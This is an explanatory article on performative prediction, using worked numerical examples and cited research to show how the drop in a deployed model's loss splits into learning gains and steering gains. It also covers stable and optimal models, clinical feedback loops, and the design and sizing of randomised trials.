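# Separating accuracy gains from steering gains when predictions change outcomes

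## How a prediction can change the outcome it predicts

In performative prediction, using a model changes the data later used to score it. Unlike tomorrow's rain, people's behaviour often depends on the forecast, either because they hear it or because a bank, a school or a website acts on it.

*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives everyday examples of a self-fulfilling prediction and a self-negating one. In the first, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a certain video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it and watch. In the second, a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and the route fills up.

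Either effect makes an error rate hard to interpret. Suppose the platform installs a new model, and the share of its predictions that turn out wrong drops from 30% to 20% in a month. The new model may describe viewers' tastes better, or it may describe them no better than the old one did while viewers have drifted towards whatever the platform puts in front of them. The error rate is 20% in both cases, but only a model that captures tastes would also predict well for viewers who pick from an unsorted list. The error rate can also mislead in the opposite direction. A traffic service's error can rise even though it models drivers better than before, because more drivers now follow its advice.

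### Public forecasts before machine learning

In the 1920s, many economists hoped that new statistical methods would let them forecast the economy. Morgenstern (1928), in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting"), argued that these methods would fail. He reasoned that when a forecaster with authority and reach publishes a forecast, people act on it, and their actions change the figures it was meant to predict. He thought this problem affected predictions about the social world in general, but not predictions about nature.

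Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) gave a formal reply in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They worked on prices, while Herbert Simon worked on election forecasts, where voters may flock to the predicted winner or rally to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction can change events and still come true.

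The argument can be shown in one dimension. Let ŷ be a candidate's published vote share, between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the share that the candidate receives after publication. A forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The result cannot fall below a forecast of 0 or exceed a forecast of 1, so the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ = 0 and at most zero when ŷ = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the gap must equal zero for at least one forecast. That forecast is still correct after it is published. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same for forecasts of several quantities at once.

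Suppose supporters grow complacent as the published forecast ŷ rises, so that the candidate's vote share is R(ŷ) = 0.66 − 0.2ŷ. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 54%, but if the pollster publishes 55%, the candidate gets exactly 55%.

The three economists proved that a correct forecast exists. To work it out, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the forecaster would have to know every equation that makes up R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. A forecaster might never manage this, but could still reach the correct forecast without knowing any of it. Suppose the pollster publishes weekly and each time repeats the voting intentions that the last forecast produced. The published figure runs 60, 54, 55.2, 54.96 and approaches 55, the forecast that comes true, even though the pollster has no idea why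 voters respond as they do.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public predictions in a model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

### The distribution map and live loss

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers long left this feedback out of their theory. In the standard set-up, a modeller has examples of features (what one knows about a person beforehand) and outcomes (what one wants to predict), and assumes they all come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped only the assumption of a fixed distribution in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field.

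The framework starts with the usual loss, a number for how wrong a prediction was. With squared error, a forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 if the event happens (coded as 1) and 0.64 if it does not (coded as 0). Deploying a model means putting it to use, so that people see its predictions or somebody acts on them. The framework adds a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of people's features and outcomes that results from deploying model θ. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on people as they behave when model φ is deployed. The two models can differ, as when an analyst scores a new model on records collected while the old one was deployed.

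When a model is scored on the population that its own deployment produces, its loss is the live loss, Risk(θ, D(θ)), which the literature calls performative risk. Because θ determines both the predictions and the population, a new model can lower this loss by predicting better or by changing people. The next section separates these two effects. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) examines how much a firm can change people.

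The map deliberately leaves out recessions, fashions and every other cause of change except the deployment itself. It also has no memory, so the same model produces the same distribution whenever someone deploys it. It describes people after they have finished adjusting, and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this may take hours for traffic and years for loan applicants. A loss measured in the first week after a launch may therefore differ from the live loss in the definition.

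The original framework also always has some model in place. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the framework therefore cannot express the effect of introducing a model where there was none. Anyone who wants that comparison has to add "no model" to the list of possible deployments.

The average loss also depends on whose losses are included. An app's existing users may react to its predictions differently from the wider population of potential users. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study both groups in *Performative Learning Theory*. In their worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population negates them. A developer who looked only at existing users would then see a low loss and wrongly expect the same for everyone else.

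### Potential outcomes, and two routes of influence

D(θ) describes a population, but the changes happen to individual people. Under one model, a bank might predict that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and charge 14% interest, and the applicant defaults. Under another, the bank might predict a low risk and charge 6%, and the same applicant repays. These are the applicant's two potential outcomes, one for each deployment. Because the bank deploys only one model, it sees only one of these outcomes, and nobody can determine the effect of the prediction from this applicant's file.

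Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write the average version of this idea as E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], which is the expected outcome for people with features x if someone sets their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, so the expression describes what would happen to these people if the bank gave them this score, which is a harder question than what happened to the people who received it.

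In the loan case, the prediction doesn't change the applicant's income and payment history on the day of application, but it changes the chance of default for someone with that income and history. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines this influence for yes-or-no outcomes by letting the probability of a "yes" depend on both the features and the prediction. A modeller who ignores this influence can make larger errors when the deployed model changes. If each extra unit of prediction adds α units to the outcome, and the modeller fits a perfect model under one deployment and then uses it under another, the bounds that Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang derived imply that squared error increases by α² times the average squared difference between the two deployed models' predictions.

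A prediction can instead influence the features it is based on. An applicant who learns that the bank looks at open credit lines may close a few, which improves the score without making repayment any likelier. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. In strategic classification, the standard model of such behaviour, researchers conventionally assume that the person's true outcome stays the same. Under that assumption, the bank's applicants look safer but default as often as before. Real lending can involve both routes at once.

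Sometimes the institution wants its predictions to change the outcome. Some American school districts predict each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low scores. If the help works, some pupils the model had marked as unlikely to graduate do graduate, and the model's error goes up. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in such settings.

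### Stable models and optimal models

With a fixed population there is one sensible meaning of "the best model". Once deployment moves the population there are two. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

θ is stable if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ)).

A modeller who deploys a stable model, collects fresh data and retrains gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest live loss of all the models available:

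θ is optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ′)).

Stability and optimality differ in the second argument. A test for stability compares rival models on one fixed population, while a test for optimality evaluates each model on the population that would result from using that model.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable model and the optimal model can differ. Each person has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The model predicts that an event will happen with probability 1/2 + θX, so a larger θ moves predictions further from 1/2. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ measures how informative the feature is by itself and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The figures below are for a person with X = +1 when μ and ε are both 0.2; the live loss is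 the same for people with X = −1.

| Model | θ | Predicted probability | Actual probability | Live loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if predictions had no influence | 0.200 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model is exactly right about the people it is applied to. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme by more than six percentage points, but it still has the lower loss because those predictions make outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A reader's comment on the online post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* likewise notes that a forecaster can improve its score both by moving closer to the truth and by making the world more predictable.

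Retraining leads to the stable model. If θ starts at 0.2, successive rounds move it to 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25, much as the pollster's forecast approached 55%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have a single clear minimum) and people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. They also showed that if the loss is strongly convex and changes only gradually with the data, a weak response keeps every stable model close to every optimal one.

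When a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people respond, there may be no stable model. Another of their examples can be read as a forecast of congestion. Drivers avoid a road if the forecast is 1/2 or more and jam it if the forecast is lower, so with retraining the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The optimal forecast is 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 every time.

Someone judging a deployed model can test whether it is stable using only data from the current deployment. Certifying that it is optimal is much harder, because those data generally provide no information about the live loss of models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

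Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecast can seem well calibrated and still be very inaccurate. He proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, without the continuity that the 1954 argument required. Suppose, though, that an event has probability p + 0.01 when the published forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster who mixes evenly between one half and a number slightly above it is right on average, and can come arbitrarily close to passing every calibration test that varies continuously with the forecast. The squared error is about 1/4, no better than treating each case as a coin toss. A forecaster who always announces 1, using no information about individuals, has a squared error of only 0.01, because the event then happens with probability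 0.99.

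## Splitting a fall in loss into learning and steering

How a fall in loss divides between learning and steering depends partly on which outcome, population, loss, time horizon and reference model the analyst chooses. Two analysts who choose differently can get different splits for the same launch, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

### Choices to make before measuring

A video platform could predict whether a user clicks on a video, watches it to the end or rates it highly a week later. Moving a video to the top of the page probably affects clicks more than ratings, so steering will usually look larger when the platform predicts clicks. The outcome also limits how accurate any model can be. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) separates irreducible error, which depends only on the outcome and the features available to predict it, from learning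 error, which also depends on how someone builds the model.

The choice of population matters because people can leave. Suppose half of a platform's users watch a video with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.9, and the model predicts both probabilities exactly. The average squared error is 0.17. If the less predictable half quit, the error drops to 0.09, although neither the model nor the remaining users have changed. An analyst who averages over current users will count this drop as steering if the launch drove those people away. An analyst who tracks everyone present at launch has to decide what to record for the people who left.

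The choice of loss determines which improvements are measured. For a user who watches with probability 0.9, a model that predicts 0.6 and a model that predicts 0.9 both classify the outcome as "watch", so each is wrong 10% of the time. Their expected squared errors are 0.18 and 0.09. Replacing the first model with the second is therefore a learning gain in squared error but not in the error rate.

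The time horizon matters because people adjust gradually. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) studies populations whose behaviour depends on both the current model and their state before its launch. An early measurement can therefore miss some of the steering and include some delayed response to the old model.

Finally, the reference model φ supplies the population for the comparison. It can be the previous model, no prediction at all, or an uninformative model that makes the same prediction for everyone. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, distinguish a "deployment effect", the change in the average outcome compared with having no system, from a "retraining effect", the change compared with the previous version. In their simulated example, a system warns that someone is at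 risk and that person gets help. The developers then retrain the system on the resulting data, in which the high-risk people did well. The retrained version underestimates the risk, so fewer people get help. Outcomes are worse than with the previous version but no worse than with no system, because in this example a warning can only help.

If the reference is "no prediction", there is a population but no old predictions to score. The analyst then needs a stand-in, such as predicting the average rate for everyone, to define a learning gain.

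### The identity

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner write the live loss of a new model θ as the sum of two terms:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on people as they behave under the reference model. The bracketed term is the change in that loss when people respond to the new model instead.

They rightly call this a tautology, since the right-hand side adds a number and then subtracts it again. The equation holds for any two models and any pattern of human behaviour, so no data could contradict it. It is still useful because it introduces Risk(θ, D(φ)), which an ordinary before-and-after comparison leaves out. Without that number, an analyst knows the loss before and after the launch but cannot divide the difference between learning and steering.

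A firm can minimise the first term using records it already has. *Performative Power* calls this ex-ante optimisation. To minimise the sum of both terms, which the paper calls ex-post optimisation, the firm needs experiments or a model of how people respond to its predictions.

The identity describes the level of the live loss. To split a fall, subtract each side from the old model's live loss, Risk(φ, D(φ)). This gives two gains that add up to the total:

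Learning gain = Risk(φ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))

Steering gain = Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(θ))

The steering gain is the bracket with its sign reversed, so a positive number means lower loss. The name is accurate only if the two populations differ solely in which model is deployed. If the records for D(φ) come from December and those for D(θ) from January, the "steering gain" also includes the effect of anything else that changed between the two months.

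### A worked example

Suppose a video platform has two equally common types of user. Without any influence from predictions, the first type watches a certain video with probability 0.7 and the second type with probability 0.3. A prediction q adds 0.5(q − 0.5) to a user's probability of watching, so predictions above 0.5 raise it, predictions below 0.5 lower it, and a prediction of exactly 0.5 has no effect.

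The old model predicts 0.5 for everyone. The new model predicts 0.8 for the first type and 0.2 for the second, and after its launch the probabilities move to 0.85 and 0.15.

If a user watches with probability p and the model predicts q, the expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Before anyone has reacted, the new model's expected squared error for the first type of user is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22. It is the same for the second type because the example is symmetrical. The other three losses are calculated the same way.

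| | Old population (70% and 30% watch) | New population (85% and 15% watch) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (predicts 50% for all) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New model (predicts 80% and 20%) | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The platform's ordinary monitoring would show a loss of 0.25 before the launch and 0.13 after it, a fall of 0.12. Measuring the 0.22 requires shadow scoring or something equivalent, and measuring the other 0.25 requires running the old model on the new records.

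By the definitions above, the learning gain is 0.25 − 0.22 = 0.03 and the steering gain is 0.22 − 0.13 = 0.09, so three quarters of the improvement came from users changing.

### Why the order matters

That calculation changed the model first and the population second. We can also change the population first. If the old model stays in place while the population changes, the loss remains at 0.25, so the steering gain is 0. Switching to the new model then lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.13, a learning gain of 0.12. Reversing the order therefore reduces steering's share of the improvement from three quarters to zero, even though the four numbers in the table are the same.

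| Order | Learning gain | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then population | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Population first, then model | 0.12 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.075 | 0.045 |

The two orders give different results because the effect of each change depends on the other. Making users more distinct from each other helps only a model that makes different predictions for them. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) describes the general case, in which a quantity depends on two factors and changing both has a joint effect in addition to the effect of each factor alone. Here the joint effect lowers the loss by 0.09, and each order attributes all of it to whichever factor changes second.

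Economists have faced this problem since the 1970s. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition splits a gap in average pay between two groups into one part due to differences in characteristics, such as experience, and another due to differences in how employers reward them. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces the idea to a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for comparing rates such as death rates.

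Suppose men average 10 years of experience and women 6, everyone has the same starting pay, and each year adds $1 to a man's hourly pay and 50 cents to a woman's. The gap is $7 an hour. An analyst who values the four extra years at the men's rate attributes $4 of the gap to experience and $3 to unequal rewards. At the women's rate, the split is $2 for experience and $5 for unequal rewards.

The choice can reverse a conclusion. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared death rates of men and women in intensive care across 139 subsets of one dataset. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer. In one subset, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. With women as the reference, men's condition on admission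 added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference, it reduced the gap by 0.7 points, although the reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Better models and more data do not remove the ambiguity, and Quintero and colleagues advise always reporting both directions.

They see no natural direction in a comparison between two hospitals. A launch is different, since one population existed first and the new model caused the change to the other. Each order fits a practical question:

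- Changing the model first tells the platform how much the loss would have fallen if it had computed the new predictions and kept them hidden. The steering gain is then the effect of releasing them. This is the right order for checking a claim that a model understands people better.
- Changing the population first tells the platform how much worse it would do by returning to the old predictions while users kept their new habits. This suits a decision about what to do next, if those habits will last.

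Changing the population first can leave large steering effects undetected. If the old model always forecasts 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome, its squared error is 0.25 however people behave. The steering gain calculated in this order is then exactly zero, even if the new model has greatly changed everyone's behaviour.

A popular solution is to average over all possible orders, which *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) connects to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the example, the average is 0.075 for learning and 0.045 for steering. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the same rule to attribute a change in a model's performance to simultaneous shifts in several distributions, where there may be no good reason to prefer one order. With only a model and a population, the average's purpose is less clear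 because it describes neither situation in the list above. Quintero and colleagues add that a small average can come from two small numbers or from two large ones with opposite signs. It's safer to publish all four losses, so that readers can calculate any of these splits.

The steering gain may combine two changes, because deployment can alter people's features as well as their outcomes given those features. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the two by comparing the model's loss at each set of features, over a distribution of features that both populations share. On the invented platform, the two types stay equally common, so the steering gain comes entirely from changes in outcomes.

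### The same launch with other choices

The split also depends on the loss and the time horizon. Suppose the platform reports its error rate, and the old model, which favors neither outcome, guesses by tossing a coin, so its error rate is 50%. The new model would have an error rate of 30% on the old population and has one of 15% on the new population. If we change the model before the population, the learning gain is 20 percentage points and the steering gain is 15. Learning makes up more than half of the improvement in error rate, compared with a quarter of the improvement in squared error.

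If users have moved only halfway after one week, to probabilities of 0.775 and 0.225, the new model's squared error is 0.175. The learning gain is still 0.03, but the steering gain is only 0.045, half its eventual size. A platform that stopped measuring then would attribute 40% of the fall in loss to learning.

When a platform updates its model often, the total learning gain depends on which reference model it uses. Suppose the platform starts from the old model and keeps retraining, each time predicting the frequencies it last observed. For the first type of user, the predictions run 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and so on towards 0.9, which is the stable model. If the platform compares each version with the one before, it records learning gains of 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025 and so on, which add up to about 0.053. But if it compares the final model with the original one, the learning gain is zero. Predicting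 0.9 for people who originally watched 70% of the time gives a squared error of 0.25, the same as the old model's error from predicting 0.5 for everyone.

Each individual figure is correct, because each update did fit the current users better than the previous one. But those users had already moved in response to earlier updates, so someone judging a claim about several years of improvement should ask for a comparison with the original reference as well as a sum of yearly gains.

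### How much of the loss was avoidable

A second way to account for the fall starts from how hard the outcomes are to predict. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, set out the standard result for squared error on yes-or-no outcomes. For a person with true probability p and prediction q:

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part is the lowest loss any model could attain with the same features. It is largest when p is one half and shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. The second part is the excess over that minimum, which is zero if the prediction equals the true probability.

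| | Lowest attainable loss | Excess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old population | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| New model, new population | 0.1275 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| Fall | 0.0825 | 0.0375 | 0.12 |

The loss fell by 0.0825 because outcomes became easier to predict, and by another 0.0375 because the predictions came closer to the true probabilities.

Only 0.03 of that 0.0375 is a learning gain, because the new model would have cut the excess from 0.04 to 0.01 on the old population. The remaining 0.0075 came from users moving closer to what the model predicted for them. The new model's prediction of 0.8 was 0.1 away from the old probability of 0.7, but it is only 0.05 away from the new probability of 0.85. Adding the 0.0075 to the 0.0825 gives the steering gain of 0.09.

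This accounting shows what kind of steering took place by separating people becoming more predictable in general from people moving towards one model's predictions. It also requires more information. Two models scored on the same people share the same lowest attainable loss, so that part cancels and the analyst can measure the learning gain without knowing anybody's true probability. It doesn't cancel across two populations, so the analyst has to estimate the probabilities, and any error in them assigns some of the fall in loss to the wrong category.

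The lowest attainable loss also depends on which features count as available. The figure of 0.21 applies to a model that can tell the two types of user apart. Without that information, the lowest attainable loss on the old population is 0.25, which the old model already achieved. An analyst who compared 0.25 with 0.1275 would attribute the whole fall of 0.1225 to outcomes becoming easier to predict, although part of it comes from giving the new model a feature that the old one lacked.

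### When worse predictions give a lower live loss

The platform can lower its live loss further by exaggerating its predictions. Suppose it predicts 1 for the first type of user and 0 for the second. Their probabilities move to 0.95 and 0.05, and the live loss is 0.05, the lowest any model can reach here. On the old population, the same predictions have a squared error of 0.30, which is worse than predicting 0.5 for everyone.

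The table compares several models with the original, changing the model first. Each row gives the prediction for the first type of user, and the second type gets the opposite prediction.

| Prediction | Loss on old population | Live loss | Learning gain | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (old model) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 (best on old population) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 (new model) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
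| 0.9 (stable) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 (optimal) | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

Each increase beyond 0.7 makes the model a worse description of people as they originally were but lowers the live loss. A team that picked models by their results on old records would choose 0.7, while a team that tried each model on a separate group of users, waited for them to adjust and kept the one with the lowest loss would choose 1.0. The second team would see squared error fall by 80%, even if nobody on it intended to influence users.

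This depends on how strongly people respond. A prediction moves users by half its distance from 0.5, which is a strong response. With a weaker response, exaggeration would stop reducing the loss at a less extreme prediction, as in the biased-coin example, where the optimal prediction was 83%.

### The split for small changes

The same division appears in the gradient of the live loss, which describes how the loss changes when someone adjusts a model slightly. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write the gradient as the sum of two terms:

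∇ live loss = ∇₁ + ∇₂

The first term, ∇₁, is the change in loss from adjusting the predictions while the population stays fixed. The second, ∇₂, is the change in loss from the population's response while the predictions stay fixed.

On the invented platform, raising the first type's prediction by 0.01 and lowering the second type's by the same amount always reduces the live loss by 0.004, but the source of the reduction depends on the first type's starting prediction. At 0.5, all of it comes from better fit. At 0.8, better fit contributes 0.001 and the population's response contributes 0.003. At the stable prediction of 0.9, the fit term is zero and the whole reduction comes from the population's response. Ordinary retraining follows only the fit term, so it stops at 0.9, while a method that follows both terms continues to 1.0.

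Izzo and colleagues built such a method, called performative gradient descent. The fit term is easy to estimate because it is an average over the data that the current model produces. The second term requires knowing how the data would change under a slightly different model. To estimate this change, Izzo and colleagues assume that the data follow a distribution of known shape, such as a bell curve whose mean depends on the model. The method begins with a few rounds of ordinary retraining and records the mean each time. It then compares these deployments to estimate how far the mean moves when the model's parameters change, and uses that estimate to calculate the second term.

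The method requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which is difficult when there are thousands of parameters. But Izzo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it converges to the optimal model, whereas retraining can end up far from it. In one of their examples, retraining in small steps, if it converges, reaches a parameter twice as large as the optimal one.

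The gradient also implies that if the platform moved from 0.5 to 0.8 in tiny steps and let users adjust after each one, the fit terms would add up to 0.075 and the population terms to 0.045. These are the Shapley figures, though the match depends on the simple form of this example. A single jump to 0.8 gave a learning gain of only 0.03, so a firm that ships many small updates and measures each against the last will report more learning than one that makes the same change all at once.

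### Negative steering gains

Steering gains are negative when people's response makes the predictions less accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays up and the prediction is counted as wrong.

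As an invented example, suppose half the patients have an 80% risk if untreated and the other half 20%. An old forecast gave everyone 50%, with a squared error of 0.25. A new model predicts 80% and 20%, which are the correct risks without treatment, so its squared error would be 0.16 if no one were treated. Doctors then treat everyone in the high-risk half, which lowers their risk to 20% and raises the model's live loss to 0.34.

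The learning gain is 0.09 and the steering gain is −0.18, so the loss has risen by 0.09. The share of patients with dangerously low blood pressure has fallen from 50% to 20%, but a hospital that looked only at the live loss might switch the model off.

The lowest attainable loss is 0.16 before and after, because a 20% risk is as uncertain as an 80% risk. The patients' risk moved away from the predictions, but the patients became no harder to predict. A model of treated patients could get back to 0.16, but it would make a poor alarm because it would no longer identify the patients who need treatment. Boeken and colleagues argue that this kind of alarm should predict the risk a person would face with no system in place. By that standard, the relevant loss is the model's loss on the untreated population.

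A positive steering gain can be bad news for the same reason. Balcarcel and colleagues also imagine a model that estimates a patient's chance of surviving severe lung failure, in a hospital that refuses a form of life support to anyone below 10%. The model gives 9% to patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them the treatment, they die, and the updated model predicts 0%. If survival in this group falls from 9% to zero, the squared error of the original prediction falls from about 0.082 to 0.008, so the model appears about ten times more accurate because patients who might have lived have died.

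*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that deploying a model can harm a group of patients even while the model continues to separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. The paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the distribution of outcomes, and so was not useful for deciding on treatment. The sign of a steering gain shows whether people moved towards the predictions or away from them in a way that affected the loss. An analyst has to look at the outcomes directly to find out whether the change was good for those people.

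### When people respond to a different model

So far, we have assumed that people react to the same model that the firm evaluates. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. A bank might publish a simple credit-scoring tool that applicants adapt to, but make its real decisions with a private model. An airline might show one price on a comparison site and charge another on its own site. The paper's framework, decoupled performative prediction, evaluates a private model θ_M on the population that a public model θ_D produces, so the loss is Risk(θ_M, D(θ_D)).

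In the worked example, the loss of the new model on the old population was a hypothetical number used for accounting. Here, a firm can use one model to influence the population and another to predict its outcomes. It can still use the same model for both, so its best result is never worse than the ordinary optimum. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the loss, its best result is strictly better whenever the ordinary optimal model is not stable. The invented platform could show users predictions of 1 and 0, which would move their probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, and privately predict those values. Its loss would be 0.0475, slightly below the 0.05 it gets by using the exaggerated predictions for both purposes.

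They also consider firms that hold back because users might notice, and add a "deception cost" that grows with the distance between the two models. This cost limits how much the firm can gain from separating the models, but they argue that a cost firms impose on themselves is not enough to protect users.

Separating the private and public models makes part of the split easier. If applicants respond only to the public model and the bank changes only the private one, the whole fall in loss is a learning gain. If the bank changes only the public model, the whole fall is a steering gain, even though the bank's records would show no change in the model that makes the decisions. The analyst therefore needs a history of what the bank showed people as well as of the models it used.

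## Running an experiment that separates the two

Once a firm has launched a new model for everyone, it can no longer observe how people would have behaved under the old one. A randomised trial keeps both populations in existence at the same time. The video platform in the worked example could run one in five steps:

1. Choose the outcome, the loss and the length of the trial before it starts.
2. Assign each user at random to one of two arms. Deploy the old model in the first arm and the new model in the second.
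3. Run both models for every user in both arms, on the same features and before the user decides whether to watch. Act on the live model's prediction and store the other one unseen, as a shadow score.
4. Give users time to adjust, then record who watches the video.
5. Calculate both models' losses in both arms.

If the arms are large, the trial reproduces all four losses from the worked example:

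| | First arm (old model live) | Second arm (new model live) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's loss | 0.25 (live) | 0.25 (shadow) |
| New model's loss | 0.22 (shadow) | 0.13 (live) |

The learning gain is the difference between the two models' losses on the same users in the first arm, 0.25 − 0.22 = 0.03. The steering gain is the difference in the new model's loss between the arms, 0.22 − 0.13 = 0.09. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance, so the steering gain comes from the deployment. An analyst who prefers to change the population first can use the old model's shadow loss in the second arm.

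An easy mistake in step 3 is to calculate shadow scores months later from users' current viewing histories. Those histories may already include the video, which would make the shadow model look better than it was. The platform can calculate the scores later only if it has stored the features exactly as they were at the time. It should also freeze both models until the trial ends, because otherwise each would learn from users whose behaviour the other had changed.

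The kinds of influence a trial can detect depend on when it assigns people to a model. Suppose a bank assigns applicants after they have filled in the form. The trial can measure how the bank's decision affects repayment, but not how a model affects what applicants do beforehand to look safer, such as closing a credit line, because they did those things without knowing which model would score them.

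Running the arms at the same time keeps drift, meaning changes that would have happened without the launch, out of the comparison. Suppose the two types' tastes grow further apart between December and January for unrelated reasons, so that without any influence from predictions they would watch with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. The new model still moves each type's probability by 0.15. A platform that compared the new model's shadow loss in December (0.22) with its live loss in January (0.10) would report a steering gain of 0.12. A trial held in January would compare a shadow loss of 0.19 in the first arm with a live loss of 0.10 in the second, giving the correct gain of 0.09.

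*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) finds that studies of deployed clinical models often compare outcomes before and after launch, and commonly have no control group from the same period.

### How many people the trial needs

The required number of people depends on the size of the gain and on how much the loss varies from person to person. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at 5% significance. Such a trial would detect a real gain of the stated size four times out of five, and would report a gain or loss one time in twenty if there were none. For a comparison between two equal arms, the standard formula is:

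people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂) / gain²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the new model's loss in the first and second arms.

In the worked example, the new model's loss is 0.04 for a user who takes the action it predicts is more likely and 0.64 for a user who takes the other action. These values differ by 0.6, so the variance of the loss is 0.6² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more likely action.

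- In the first arm p is 0.7, so V₁ = 0.36 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0756.
- In the second arm p is 0.85, so V₂ = 0.36 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.0459.

The sum is 0.1215 and the squared gain is 0.09² = 0.0081. The trial therefore needs 7.85 × 0.1215 / 0.0081, or about 118 people per arm.

Suppose predictions influence users a tenth as strongly. The new model then moves p from 0.7 to 0.715, and the steering gain is 0.6 × 0.015 = 0.009. V₂ rises to 0.0734 because behaviour in the second arm is less predictable. The trial needs 7.85 × 0.149 / 0.000081, or about 14,400 people per arm. That is roughly 120 times as many as with the stronger influence, mostly because the formula divides by the square of the gain.

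A trial that can detect a gain may still measure it imprecisely. With 118 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval around the steering gain is about ±0.063, so a true gain of 0.09 could easily be estimated as 0.04 or 0.14. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 takes about 4,700 people per arm.

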